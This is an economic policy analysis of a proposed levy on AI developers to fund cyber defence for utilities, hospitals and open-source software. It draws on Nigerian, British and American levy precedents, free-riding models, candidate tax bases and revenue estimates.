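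A person sending 100,000 naira would have paid a levy of 500 naira. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024) lists exemptions for transactions such as letters of credit, cheque clearing and transfers between branches of the same bank, but most everyday payments were not exempt. The government suspended the levy on 14 May after a public outcry, and the central bank withdrew its order three days later, according to Channels TV's *CBN Withdraws Cybersecurity Levy Circular After FG’s Suspension* (2024). TechCabal reports that banks were due to start collecting the levy three days after that.

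A 0.5% charge could have taken a large share of a low-margin business's profit, because it would have applied to the whole value of a payment. A wholesaler who earned 2 naira on every 100 naira of goods would have given up a quarter of that profit when paying the supplier. If the goods passed through four businesses before reaching a customer, the charge could have applied at each step. Critics in the financial industry called the levy regressive.

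The levy had clearer legal authority than USAC's because it was set out in an Act. The charge failed because ordinary people would have seen it on their own transfers, with little sign of what they would get in return. A levy on AI developers would probably cause less anger, since few voters would receive the bill. It could still become unpopular if developers listed it separately on customers' invoices.

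### Britain's Economic Crime Levy

The UK's Economic Crime Levy has caused much less trouble. Companies covered by anti-money-laundering rules, such as banks and accountants, pay it if their UK revenue exceeds £10.2 million a year. The government raised the charges from April 2026 (*Economic Crime Levy*, 2025). The last column gives the charge as a share of revenue, calculated for a company just inside each revenue band.

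| UK revenue | Yearly charge | Share of revenue at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| £10.2 million to £36 million | £10,200 | 0.1% |
| £36 million to £500 million | £36,000 | 0.1% |
| £500 million to £1 billion | £500,000 | 0.1% |
| Over £1 billion | £1 million | 0.1% |

Officials chose the amounts so that no business would pay more than 0.1% of its revenue. The bands make the levy cheap to run, because a company needs to know only roughly how much revenue it has. But a company owes another £464,000 once its revenue passes £500 million, and a bank with revenue of £10 billion pays 0.01% of it, a tenth of the share paid by a firm with revenue of £10.2 million. A levy on AI developers with similar bands would take only a small share of the largest developers' revenue.

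In its first year, 2023–24, the Economic Crime Levy raised more than £90 million from 2,927 payers, according to Plenitude Consulting's *HMT Publishes Economic Crime Levy Report for 2023/24* (2025). The government spent £90 million that year, including over £40 million on technology and almost £13 million on staff. Receipts for 2024–25 were £96.9 million, according to Gherson's *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25* (2026).

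The money moved much faster than in the American schools pilot, probably because it went to a few existing public bodies. They include the National Crime Agency, the Crown Prosecution Service and Companies House, the register of companies, according to HM Treasury's *ECL Report 2023 24*. The Treasury also decided in advance how to divide £300 million over three years, so these bodies could plan. A cyber-defence levy could work the same way if it paid for a national team that helped utilities after attacks. Spending would be slower if the levy paid for equipment for each utility.

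Gherson, a law firm, says enforcement against cryptocurrency crime has become more sophisticated and the authorities are better at recovering assets. It is hard to tell how much the levy contributed, because other public money supports the same work.

The main dispute is over who should pay. Non-profit housing associations fall under the levy if they carry out regulated activities. Asked about this in February 2026, a Treasury minister said the levy applied to any organisation doing such work and took no more than 0.1% of its revenue (Parallel Parliament, *Housing Associations*, 2026). An AI levy might raise the same question about a university or charity that trained a large model.

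### Who finally bears a levy

In three of the four schemes, customers pay, or would have paid, most or all of the charge. Airlines add the security fee to the ticket, and Nigerian banks would have deducted the levy from transfers. American telecoms companies may pass their contributions on to customers, and most do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC stops them only from adding more than the official rate to the interstate part of a bill.

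Economists estimate that customers pay roughly *S* / (*S* + *D*) of a small charge on sales in a competitive market. *D* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which companies increase supply when they receive 1% more. The side that responds more strongly to price changes pays the smaller share.

Suppose a government charged AI developers 2% of their sales, and *S* was 3. If customers had few alternatives and *D* was 1, they would bear three-quarters of the charge, or $1.50 per $100 of sales. If they could easily switch to a model that the levy did not cover, *D* might be 9, and they would bear a quarter, or 50 cents. Developers would then pay more of the levy and also lose more business. The real market has only a few large sellers, so the actual shares could differ a good deal.

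Who bears a levy also depends on how it is charged. A British bank that already owes the top rate of £1 million pays no more when it wins another customer, so the levy gives it little reason to raise its prices. A telecoms company owes more on each additional dollar of revenue, so it has more reason to raise them. If a legislature wanted AI developers' shareholders to bear most of a levy, a fixed yearly amount or a charge on high profits would probably work better than a percentage of sales. A fixed amount would need bands or some other adjustment to avoid overburdening small developers.

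### Do AI developers stand in the same position?

Most of these charges fall on people who have some connection to the system they fund. An airline passenger is safer because the TSA has screened everyone else on the plane. A telephone customer in a city can call a farm that the Universal Service Fund helped to connect. Banks pay the Economic Crime Levy to fight crimes they do not commit, but criminals move money through them, and honest banks gain from a financial system that people trust.

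AI developers have a much weaker connection with hospitals and water utilities. A data centre may use a utility's water, but so do other local businesses. Some utilities buy AI, which gives the developer a small interest in their survival. If the rural utility spends $5,000 a year on a model, the developer stands to lose at most that yearly revenue, while 4,000 households could lose their water. If shared benefit were the only basis for a levy, it would make more sense to charge the households, or taxpayers generally.

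A supporter of the levy could reply that the Universal Service Fund stopped following this principle long ago. A person who pays for an interstate call gets no benefit from a firewall at a school in another state. The pilot shows that a regulator can charge one industry for other organisations' cyber security. But the fund was already helping to pay for the schools' networks, so protecting them also protected its earlier spending. AI developers have made no comparable investment in most water utilities.

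The universal-service idea is more persuasive for access to AI. Congress acted because companies had good reason to neglect rural and poor customers, leaving them without a service that others found essential. Small utilities may likewise find that the best models for defence are too expensive, or that developers offer them to large companies first. A charge on AI revenue could pay for access and for people to help utilities use the models. Supporters could not copy the 1996 law unchanged, because it requires the FCC to consider whether most households already subscribe to a service. This argument also would not cover new pump controllers, which account for much of the rural utility's $200,000 bill.

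### Free software as shared infrastructure

The case for charging AI developers for a shared system is stronger when that system is free software, because they use it themselves. They write and run models with free tools such as Python, and a flaw in a widely used tool could expose a developer's own computers as well as a hospital's. Like airline passengers, developers would be paying towards protection that also benefits them.

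Banks, carmakers and retailers also depend on free software. Suppose a government wanted to raise $500 million a year to maintain it, and AI developers accounted for 10% of commercial use. If companies paid in proportion to their use, AI developers would owe $50 million and other companies $450 million. To charge AI developers more, the government would need a reason beyond their dependence on the software, such as that volunteers now spend hours checking reports produced by AI models.

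Measuring that 10% would be hard. Companies don't have to buy licences for free programs or report which ones they use, and a small program deep inside a product may matter more than a large one. A government would probably have to use revenue from software and online services as a rough substitute. That would make the levy closer to a general charge on the technology industry than to a charge on a handful of frontier AI developers.

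## Who could free-ride on a levy, and who free-rides without one

Free-riding means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. Without a levy, a developer can leave its rivals to pay for defences that protect them all. Even under a levy, some of those who add to the danger or benefit from the defences might pay nothing.

### Five developers and a common fund

Suppose five developers rely on the same free software, and each gains $0.30 for every $1 that any of them gives to securing it. Each $1 given then produces $1.50 of benefits for the group, before counting hospitals and other users. But the developer that gives it gets back only $0.30, so it loses $0.70. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens if each developer gives either $10 million or nothing.

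| How many give $10 million | Total given | Net result for each giver | Net result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Not applicable | No gain or loss |
| One | $10 million | $7 million loss | $3 million gain |
| Four | $40 million | $2 million gain | $12 million gain |
| All five | $50 million | $5 million gain | Not applicable |

Each developer is $7 million better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, nobody gives, and each misses the $5 million it would have gained if everyone had given. A compulsory payment of $10 million each would secure that gain for all five.

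AI companies do give money, which the example doesn't explain. A gift can also improve a developer's reputation, bring in customers or persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. For a cash gift to be profitable, those gains would have to exceed 70 cents per dollar. The gains can be much smaller for usage credits. If $10 million of credits cost a developer $4 million to supply and did as much good as $10 million in cash, the developer would get back $3 million in safer software. Those other gains would then only have to exceed $1 million. This may help explain why AI companies have pledged far more in credits than in cash.

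Companies can also agree to give together, as several did for free software in March 2026. That removes the fear of giving alone, but any of them can drop out next time.

### Which defences invite free-riding

How people free-ride depends on the kind of defence. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian analyses three cases, where security depends on everyone's combined effort, the least effort anyone makes, or the most effort anyone makes. The examples and the last column of the table apply his results to a cyber-defence fund.

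| Security depends on | Example | What happens without a law | Where a fund could help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effort | Searching a shared program for flaws | Whoever has the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others wait | Whoever can search most cheaply |
| Least effort | Protecting linked computers, where an attacker who enters one can reach the rest | Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member | The least protected member |
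| Best effort | Writing a patch that everyone can install | One organisation writes it, and the others wait | The most capable team |

In the first and last cases of Varian's model, only one organisation does any work. In practice, several companies search the same free software for flaws, partly for the private reasons above. The model still explains why one fund might need two kinds of grant, one for repairing common programs and one for helping the least protected users install the repairs.

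### Voluntary payments in British gambling

Britain recently replaced the gambling industry's voluntary payments with a levy. Before the levy, gambling companies had to give something each year towards research, education and treatment for gambling harm, but the regulator could not set the amount. Some gave as little as £1 a year, according to the UK government's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced*.

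Political pressure greatly increased the total. In July 2019, after meetings with the minister responsible, five large operators promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% over four years. Annual giving across the industry rose from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. The five companies, which mergers had reduced to four, also exceeded a related £100 million pledge by £22.5 million (PoliticsHome's *BGC members donate record £172.5 million*). Ministers had been able to impose a levy since 2005 but had not done so, which suggests that the threat of a law can raise money for a long time.

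But the burden was uneven. The charity GambleAware, which received most of the money, reports that the four largest operators gave £46.6 million of its £49.5 million in donations in 2023–24. These figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because the industry says other companies gave around £10 million a year across all recipients.

The government also wanted the money to be independent of the industry. In 2022, NHS England stopped taking £1.2 million a year from GambleAware because it was uneasy about relying on voluntary industry funding. An industry body offered to extend the 1% rate to its other online members, but ministers went ahead with a levy.

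The UK government's gambling levy began in April 2025. Companies pay a share of their gross gambling yield, roughly the stakes they keep after paying winners. *Statutory gambling levy* gives the main rates as 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for betting shops and land-based casinos, and 0.2% for bingo halls. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90–100 million officials had forecast. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

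Much of the increase probably came from companies that had been giving little. If the four largest operators' donations were 1% of their yield, a rate of 1.1% would have cost them about £51 million. The rest of the industry would have paid nearly £70 million, compared with about £10 million a year before. This is a rough estimate, since the four companies' yield may have changed and some of it is charged at lower rates.

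There is little sign that the levy shrank the gambling industry. Total yield rose by 4.4% in the levy's first year (Dawson, 2026, *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). Profits could still have fallen, because yield is what companies earn before their costs.

The change also left a funding gap, because the large operators' four-year commitment ended in March 2024, a year before the levy started. GambleAware warned that its funding had become uncertain. Ministers expected English charities to receive the first levy grants for prevention from April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. AI companies might likewise cut their donations once a levy looked certain, so a government would need to cover the period before the first grants.

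A levy is easier to collect from gambling companies than from AI developers. A company needs a licence to offer gambling legally in Great Britain, so the regulator has a list of payers and can threaten to stop them trading. Most governments have no such list of AI developers, and a free model can spread without its publisher selling anything.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

In an investigation published in November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that American companies chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

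Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' servers. An assistant built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. A levy on developers' revenue would therefore collect nothing from this use, even if the law covered foreign companies. An American developer that gave its model away would escape the levy in the same way.

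A small levy would probably not drive many more customers to free models. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an American model and could run a free one for $600,000, including servers and staff. If the developer passed on a 2% levy in full, switching would save the company $420,000 instead of $400,000. Few companies that had stayed when they could save $400,000 would leave for another $20,000. The greater danger to the fund is that customers leave for other reasons, which would shrink the sales on which the levy is charged. They may be slow to come back, since the chairmen expect that removing Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

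Free models can also add to the cost of defence. The two House committees cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anybody can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also cite break-ins that autumn at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

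The chairmen want to reduce American dependence on Chinese technology and chose their examples accordingly. Still, the examples support a real objection to the levy, that American developers would pay for defences against models they did not make. The objection is weaker if the levy is meant only to raise money.

### Charging sales or hosting

A government could make a levy cover more AI use by collecting it at a different point in the supply chain. Faivre and Cen list developers, companies that deploy AI and owners of data centres as possible taxpayers, and say the choice depends partly on who should bear the cost and whom officials can most easily charge. The table shows which uses of AI three versions of an American levy would cover.

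| How an American company gets its AI | Levy on American developers' revenue | Levy on AI sold to American customers | Levy on AI run in American data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an American developer that uses American servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays a Chinese developer that uses Chinese servers | No | Yes, if officials can collect it | No |
| Runs a free model on rented American servers | No | No | Yes |
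| Runs a free model on its own office computers | No | No | No |

A levy on sales treats domestic and foreign sellers alike, and gives a developer no reason to move its headquarters. To collect from a seller with no office in the country, the law could make business customers pay the levy on what they buy from abroad, as many countries do with value-added tax. This would become more useful if Chinese developers charged for their models more often. The House committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

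A charge on hosting would cover Airbnb's use of Qwen, because the American server companies could add it to Airbnb's bill. But these companies rent out processors for many purposes and may not know which customers are running AI. Customers could also avoid the charge by renting servers abroad.

Defenders would pay a hosting charge too. A hospital that spent $50,000 a year on rented servers to run a free model for security work would owe $1,000 at a rate of 2%. The law could exempt small customers or security work, but officials would then have to check what customers were doing. A criminal using stolen computers would pay nothing under any of these versions.

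### Software makers

If a levy fund pays to find flaws in commercial software, the company that sells the software saves money. Since software makers share the blame for attacks, AI developers could reasonably object to covering those makers' costs. Project Glasswing already helps companies that could pay for the work themselves, such as Apple.

Varian shows that protective work can fall to the party for whom it costs more. Suppose an outage would cost a software maker $2 million and a hospital $6 million, and an hour of work on the same protection costs the maker $100 and the hospital $200. The hospital has more at stake for each dollar it spends ($30,000 against $20,000), so in his model it does all the work and the maker free-rides, although the maker could do the work for half the price. His remedy is to fine the maker $6 million if the system fails, so that it takes the hospital's loss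 into account.

A fund that paid for the work would reduce the hospital's burden but would not change the software maker's incentives. Including software makers in the levy base would at least make them contribute, but a flat charge on revenue would not reward careful ones. A low revenue threshold might also charge small firms that the levy was meant to help, and the law would have to exempt volunteers.

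A more precise rule would let the fund bill a commercial maker for flaws found at the fund's expense. If the fund spent $40,000 finding and confirming a flaw, the maker would owe that amount. The maker might dispute how serious the flaw was, and could avoid some bills by making its code harder for outsiders to examine. Makers of closed-source software usually have to write and release patches themselves, so the fund could spare them much of the cost of searching but not the cost of repair.

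### Recipients that cut their own spending

Organisations that receive help might spend less of their own money on security. Suppose a utility spends $60,000 a year on security and receives a grant of $50,000. If it then cuts its own spending to $30,000, total security spending rises by only $20,000, to $80,000. The other $30,000 of the grant has in effect gone to the utility's general budget.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by the economists Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz that predicts this kind of response. In their model of fire protection, householders do less to protect their homes when the government spends more. This theoretical result is little help in estimating how far a particular hospital would cut its budget.

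The poorest organisations probably have the least security spending to cut if they receive a grant. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, says the gap facing small infrastructure operators is "about capital, not will". If the rural utility now spends $5,000 a year on security, a $200,000 grant can replace at most $5,000 a year of its own money. Moral hazard is a bigger problem with a large hospital group that already has a security department.

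A fund could respond by requiring recipients to contribute. Equal matching could shut out the poorest, so the fund might use a sliding scale, with the rural utility paying 5% of its $200,000 bill ($10,000) and a large hospital group paying 50% of its own. The fund could also require recipients to keep up their previous security spending. That would be harsh on a utility that had spent heavily in one year to replace old equipment, and easy on one that had always neglected security.

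The fund could also set minimum standards, such as installing urgent patches within two weeks. Varian's analysis supports such a rule where security depends on whoever makes the least effort. Everyone then has to be careful, and a standard, unlike full compensation, gives each party a reason to be. Clinton similarly wants to limit government incentives to organisations that meet a realistic security standard.

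Requiring operators to meet standards before they receive a grant can exclude the same poor utilities as matching rules, since an operator may need the grant to comply. The fund could instead pay for basic work first and make later payments depend on the results. Someone would have to inspect the systems, because insurers' experience with questionnaires suggests that operators' own answers are unreliable.

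### When one organisation's security depends on another's

Help can also encourage other organisations to spend more. Kunreuther and Heal explain why using the example of two airlines deciding whether to check bags for bombs, and extend the argument to computer networks. The numbers in their example can also apply to two clinics, A and B, with linked computers.

An attack would cost either clinic $1 million. An unprotected clinic has a 10% chance each year of an attack that starts on its own computers and, if the other clinic is also unprotected, a 20% chance of one that arrives through that clinic. Protection costs $95,000 a year and stops only attacks that start on a clinic's own computers. A clinic can lose the $1 million only once. The table gives each clinic's expected yearly cost, including protection.

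| | B buys protection | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A buys protection | A: $95,000; B: $95,000 | A: $295,000; B: $100,000 |
| A does not | A: $100,000; B: $295,000 | A: $280,000; B: $280,000 |

If B is protected, protection saves A $100,000 in expected losses and is worth buying. If B is unprotected, protection saves A only $80,000, because an attack through B might cause the loss anyway, and it is not worth buying. Each clinic is therefore better off doing what the other does. Both could remain unprotected at a combined cost of $560,000, although protecting both would cost $190,000.

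A small grant to A could lead both A and B to buy protection. If a fund gave A $16,000 a year, protection would cost A $79,000, so A would buy it whatever B did. B would then gain by buying protection at the full $95,000. Kunreuther and Heal call this kind of change "tipping". A later paper, *You Only Die Once*, extends the analysis to organisations with different costs and risks.

If one unprotected member can infect all the others, the problem worsens as the network grows. When nobody else is protected, the first of *n* clinics to buy protection saves *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), where *p* is the 10% chance of an attack that starts on its own computers, *L* is the $1 million loss and *q* is the 20% chance of infection from each other clinic. The saving falls from $80,000 with two clinics to about $41,000 with five and $11,000 with eleven.

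These results depend on the links between organisations. Many water utilities have no connection to one another, so a grant to one will not tip its neighbour. A clinic can limit the danger by separating its most important systems from the shared network. B may also hold out for its own grant.

Kunreuther and Heal also consider taxes on those who stay unprotected, compulsory standards and rules set by an industry association. An airline association could tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not check them. A regional health network could similarly refuse to connect clinics that had not installed urgent patches. That would cost a levy fund nothing, but patients might suffer if a clinic lost access to their records.

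### Countries that stay out

A repair to free software protects users everywhere, so a country can gain from another country's levy without imposing its own. Suppose a $10 million repair brings $4 million of benefits to Britain and $60 million to the world as a whole. Britain would lose $6 million by paying for it alone, even though the world would gain $50 million overall. Military alliances face the same problem. In a 1966 study that Varian cites, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger members carried a disproportionate share of the cost.

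However, much of a cyber-defence fund's spending would mainly benefit the country where the money is spent. A new controller at a British pumping station, for example, protects British households. A country therefore has good reason to pay for its own equipment and technicians even if its neighbours do nothing. Free-riding is mainly a problem for shared software.

Governments could agree on a minimum rate, which would reduce developers' incentive to move. Each government would keep what it raised from sales to its own residents, apart from a fixed share that would go to common software. But each would have some reason to stay out, both to save its share and to attract developers, and an agreement without the United States and China would exclude most leading developers.

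### American retaliation

A levy outside the United States would fall mainly on American companies. The closest precedent is the digital services tax, a charge on large technology companies' revenue from services such as online advertising. France introduced one at 3% in 2019, and Italy, Austria, Spain and the UK followed, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

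Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign policies it considers unfair to American commerce. In June 2020 the first Trump administration opened investigations into digital taxes that other governments had adopted or were considering (ST&R's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*). In March 2021 the Biden administration proposed 25% tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK. It tied the amounts to what each country would collect from American companies, and dropped four other cases because no tax was in force (VATupdate's *USTR proposes 25% punitive tariff*, 2021). That June it announced the six sets of tariffs and immediately suspended them, according to the fishing industry group Saving Seafood (2021).

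The threats resumed under President Trump's second administration. In February 2025 he ordered officials to consider reopening the investigations, and that summer he threatened countries that had digital taxes with "substantial additional Tariffs" (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*). The administration later named European companies, including Accenture and Siemens, as possible targets for fees or restrictions, according to Bloomberg News. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative said he had some actions in draft in case negotiations failed (Hubacker (2026), *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). Trump has also threatened 100% tariffs on all goods from any EU country that imposes a digital tax on American companies (American Pet Products Association, *Trade & Tariff Update #34*).

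So far the United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes more than it has imposed them. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, lists no tariff in force that was aimed only at a digital services tax. A 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect in July after an investigation into digital trade and electronic payments, but the investigation also covered deforestation, ethanol and corruption. Threats can still be enough to make a country drop its tax, as Canada did in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Retaliation can also come quickly, since officials took only 82 days to reach a decision in a recent forced-labour case.

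If Britain collected £50 million a year from American AI developers and the United States set 25% tariffs to raise the same amount, the tariffs would apply to about £200 million of British goods. Exporters with no connection to AI would lose sales, and the government might come under pressure to drop the levy. Charging British and foreign developers the same rate would make the levy easier to defend, but might not prevent retaliation. Britain's digital services tax applies to companies of any nationality above a certain size, and American officials still found it discriminatory.

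An American levy would avoid this problem, because it would mostly charge American companies. But other governments could then install patches for shared software for free, leaving the United States to pay for the repairs.

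## What a levy could raise and what the money could buy

A 1% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $1 billion a year. The US government's main cybersecurity grant programme for states and local governments offered that much over four years. The amount raised would depend on what the levy was charged on, and how much the money achieved would depend on whether recipients could find people to do the work.

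### Comparing the levy bases

Faivre and Cen say that officials must be able to verify a levy's base from records, and that the choice of base should follow from the levy's purpose. The table compares five possible bases.

| Base | Ease of measurement | What it would miss | How a developer could avoid it | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy for a company that sells only AI, harder for one that builds AI into other products | Models given away free | Record AI sales as something else | Slight |
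| Computing power | Hard without detailed logs | Models that become more capable through better methods | Move the work abroad or hide it among other computing | Rewards efficiency, whether or not the model is safe |
| AI output sold | Easy from bills, hard if officials must count the output | Models that companies run for themselves | Under-report output | Discourages use, including by defenders |
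| Tested cyber capability | Hard, because results depend on the test | Models that nobody submits for testing | Submit a version that performs badly | May delay dangerous models and useful ones |
| Fixed fee per firm | Easy once the law defines who pays | Growth in the industry | Stay just outside the definition | Almost none |

### Revenue and AI output

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how governments could raise money if AI reduced people's earnings from work. They apply a long-standing result in economics that governments should generally tax what people consume, not what businesses use to produce it. If a tax makes AI more expensive for a software company, the company may do the same work in a way that costs more than AI would without the tax. They therefore prefer taxing AI output sold to final users, with an exemption for businesses, to taxing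 computing power. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Exempting sales to businesses could remove most of a cyber levy's base. If businesses bought $70 billion of $100 billion in AI services, a 1% levy on the rest would raise $300 million instead of $1 billion. The case for an exemption is also weaker at low rates, because the economic cost of a tax rises roughly with the square of its rate.

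*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, meant to replace tax revenue lost to automation. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each $1 of tokens a customer bought. The cloud company running the model would check the developer's token count. If the check failed, the company would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings.

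According to Irwin and colleagues, only the last of these methods works at present. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some produce hidden reasoning that an outside auditor cannot see. A levy on the customer's bill would need much less counting than a fixed charge per token, because company accounts already record sales.

Faivre and Cen suggest that another way to decide which sales count is to tax sales of any product that a company markets as AI. Companies benefit from the label, so they might be reluctant to drop it to avoid a 1% tax.

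### Computing power

A charge on computing power would shrink as models became more efficient. In an example from Irwin and colleagues, a developer that halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens also halves its tax, although customers receive the same output. A cyber fund would lose income in the same way, while the model remained just as useful to attackers.

A law would also have to specify which computing the levy covers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day takes around 10²⁷ operations a year, close to their figure for training a leading model. A levy on training alone might therefore miss about half the computing.

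Thresholds have a similar weakness. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls computing power "a good shorthand" for a model's sophistication, and recommends using it to decide which models the government reviews before release. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says developers can advance the frontier with less computing power than outsiders expect. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A levy that started at 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would not have applied to them.

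Efforts to slow AI development may produce better records of computing use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, and says outside evaluators will check Anthropic's figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log every job's chip hours, chip type and purpose. They think companies could manipulate basic logs, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. With an error of that size in a $1 billion levy, developers might pay $60 million too much or too little.

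Korinek and Lockwood consider a tax on computing power, which they treat as a tax on investment, a second choice while people still account for most consumption. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the debate rests on "oversimplified and overconfident predictions" about decades of technological change. The objection is weaker against a cyber levy, which would pay for present needs.

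Governments could also issue tradable permits for computing. Bornstein and Bedi describe a rule under which a company receives permits equal to a fixed share of its past use. If the share were 90%, a company that had used 100 units would have to cut its use by ten units or buy ten permits from a more efficient rival. The payment would go to the rival, so a cyber fund would gain only if the government sold the permits itself.

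### Tested capability and fixed fees

A levy on models that pass a hacking test comes closest to charging developers for the danger their models pose. American agencies already have orders to develop classified tests of frontier models' cyber abilities. But a developer would struggle to check or challenge a charge based on a classified test.

The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested 11 frontier models on 78 hacking exercises and found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can make a model look less capable than it is. If a law charged $50 million for any model that could complete a certain eight-hour hacking task, the developer of a model that failed with one million tokens but succeeded with ten million would owe nothing or $50 million,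 depending on the limit. The charge would also apply to a model that people used mainly to repair software.

A fixed fee avoids these arguments. Five developers paying $100 million each would raise $500 million a year. The fee would be about 0.15% of revenue for a developer earning $65 billion, but 10% for one earning $1 billion. Setting the fee by revenue band could reduce this difference.

For a levy meant mainly to raise money, revenue is probably the best of the five bases. A high threshold could exempt small developers.

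### What each rate would raise

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The table applies three levy rates to that figure and shows how much each would raise if revenue halved or doubled.

| Levy rate | Raised on $100 billion | If revenue halved | If revenue doubled | Economic cost at $100 billion |
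|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500 million | $250 million | $1 billion | $1.25 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $500 million | $2 billion | $5 million |
| 5% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $125 million |

The last column estimates the economic cost of the purchases a levy would discourage, on top of the money it raises. It uses the approximation ½ × *e* × *t*² × *R*, where *t* is the rate, *R* is revenue and *e* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when prices rise by 1%. The table assumes that *e* is 1 and that developers pass on the whole levy. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% brings in about five times as much money at 25 times the economic cost, though that cost remains small compared with the money raised.

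Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, they earned about $40 billion in those eight months. A 1% levy would have raised about $400 million, compared with $700 million if calculated from August's rate over the same period. The estimate for Anthropic also relies on a press report.

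The actual base could be larger, since these figures leave out Google and other developers. It could also be smaller if a country applied the levy only to sales to its own residents. If half of the $100 billion came from American customers, a 1% American levy on those sales would raise $500 million.

Future revenue is harder still to predict. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) argues that AI is a bubble. It reports estimates that companies will need an extra $2.4–3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their investment, which is five or six times what they earn now on the broadest definition of AI revenue. If sales fell, the levy would raise less while utilities still had technicians to pay. The fund could reduce this risk by spending the average of its last three years' receipts each year. After receipts of $1 billion, $2 billion and $600 million,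 it would spend $1.2 billion the next year.

### How the sums compare with the need

Nobody appears to have published a reliable total cost for the defences a levy might fund. The available figures cover different periods and different standards of security.

| Area | Rough cost | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | $800 million a year | New York's ceiling of $150,000 for smaller systems, applied to 318 systems and scaled up by population | Many systems would spend less, and the largest could spend up to $5 million |
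| Health care, narrow | $800 million | The Biden administration's 2025 budget request for about 2,000 hospitals in greatest need | It covers only basic protections |
| Health care, broad | $9 billion in the first year | The US health department's estimate for security rules it proposed in January 2025 | It includes insurers and large hospital groups that can pay for themselves |
| Local government | $250 million a year | Average size of the federal grant programme | This is what Congress offered, which may be far below the need |
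| Open-source software | $1 billion in the peak year | Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* | It is one author's proposal |

With the narrow figure for health care, the first-year total is about $2.9 billion. A 0.5% levy would cover roughly a sixth of that, a 1% levy about a third, and a 5% levy all of it, with $2.1 billion left over. The broad figure for health care alone exceeds what a 5% levy would raise. These figures exclude new encryption, for which federal agencies alone expect to need $7.1 billion over a decade.

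A levy would still be large compared with existing public budgets. CISA received about $2.9 billion in the 2024 financial year, before the later cuts, and a 1% levy would raise about a third of that. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026, with up to $10 million for the government's centre for testing AI models.

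### The backlog of repairs

Money for finding flaws would not help much if nobody had time to fix them. In November 2026, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 unresolved flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Since around the start of September, the ledger had gained only 15 fixes but 2,770 unresolved reports.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure, because maintainers had had little time to address the newest reports and the ledger may omit some fixes. Even so, reports were clearly arriving much faster than fixes were being confirmed.

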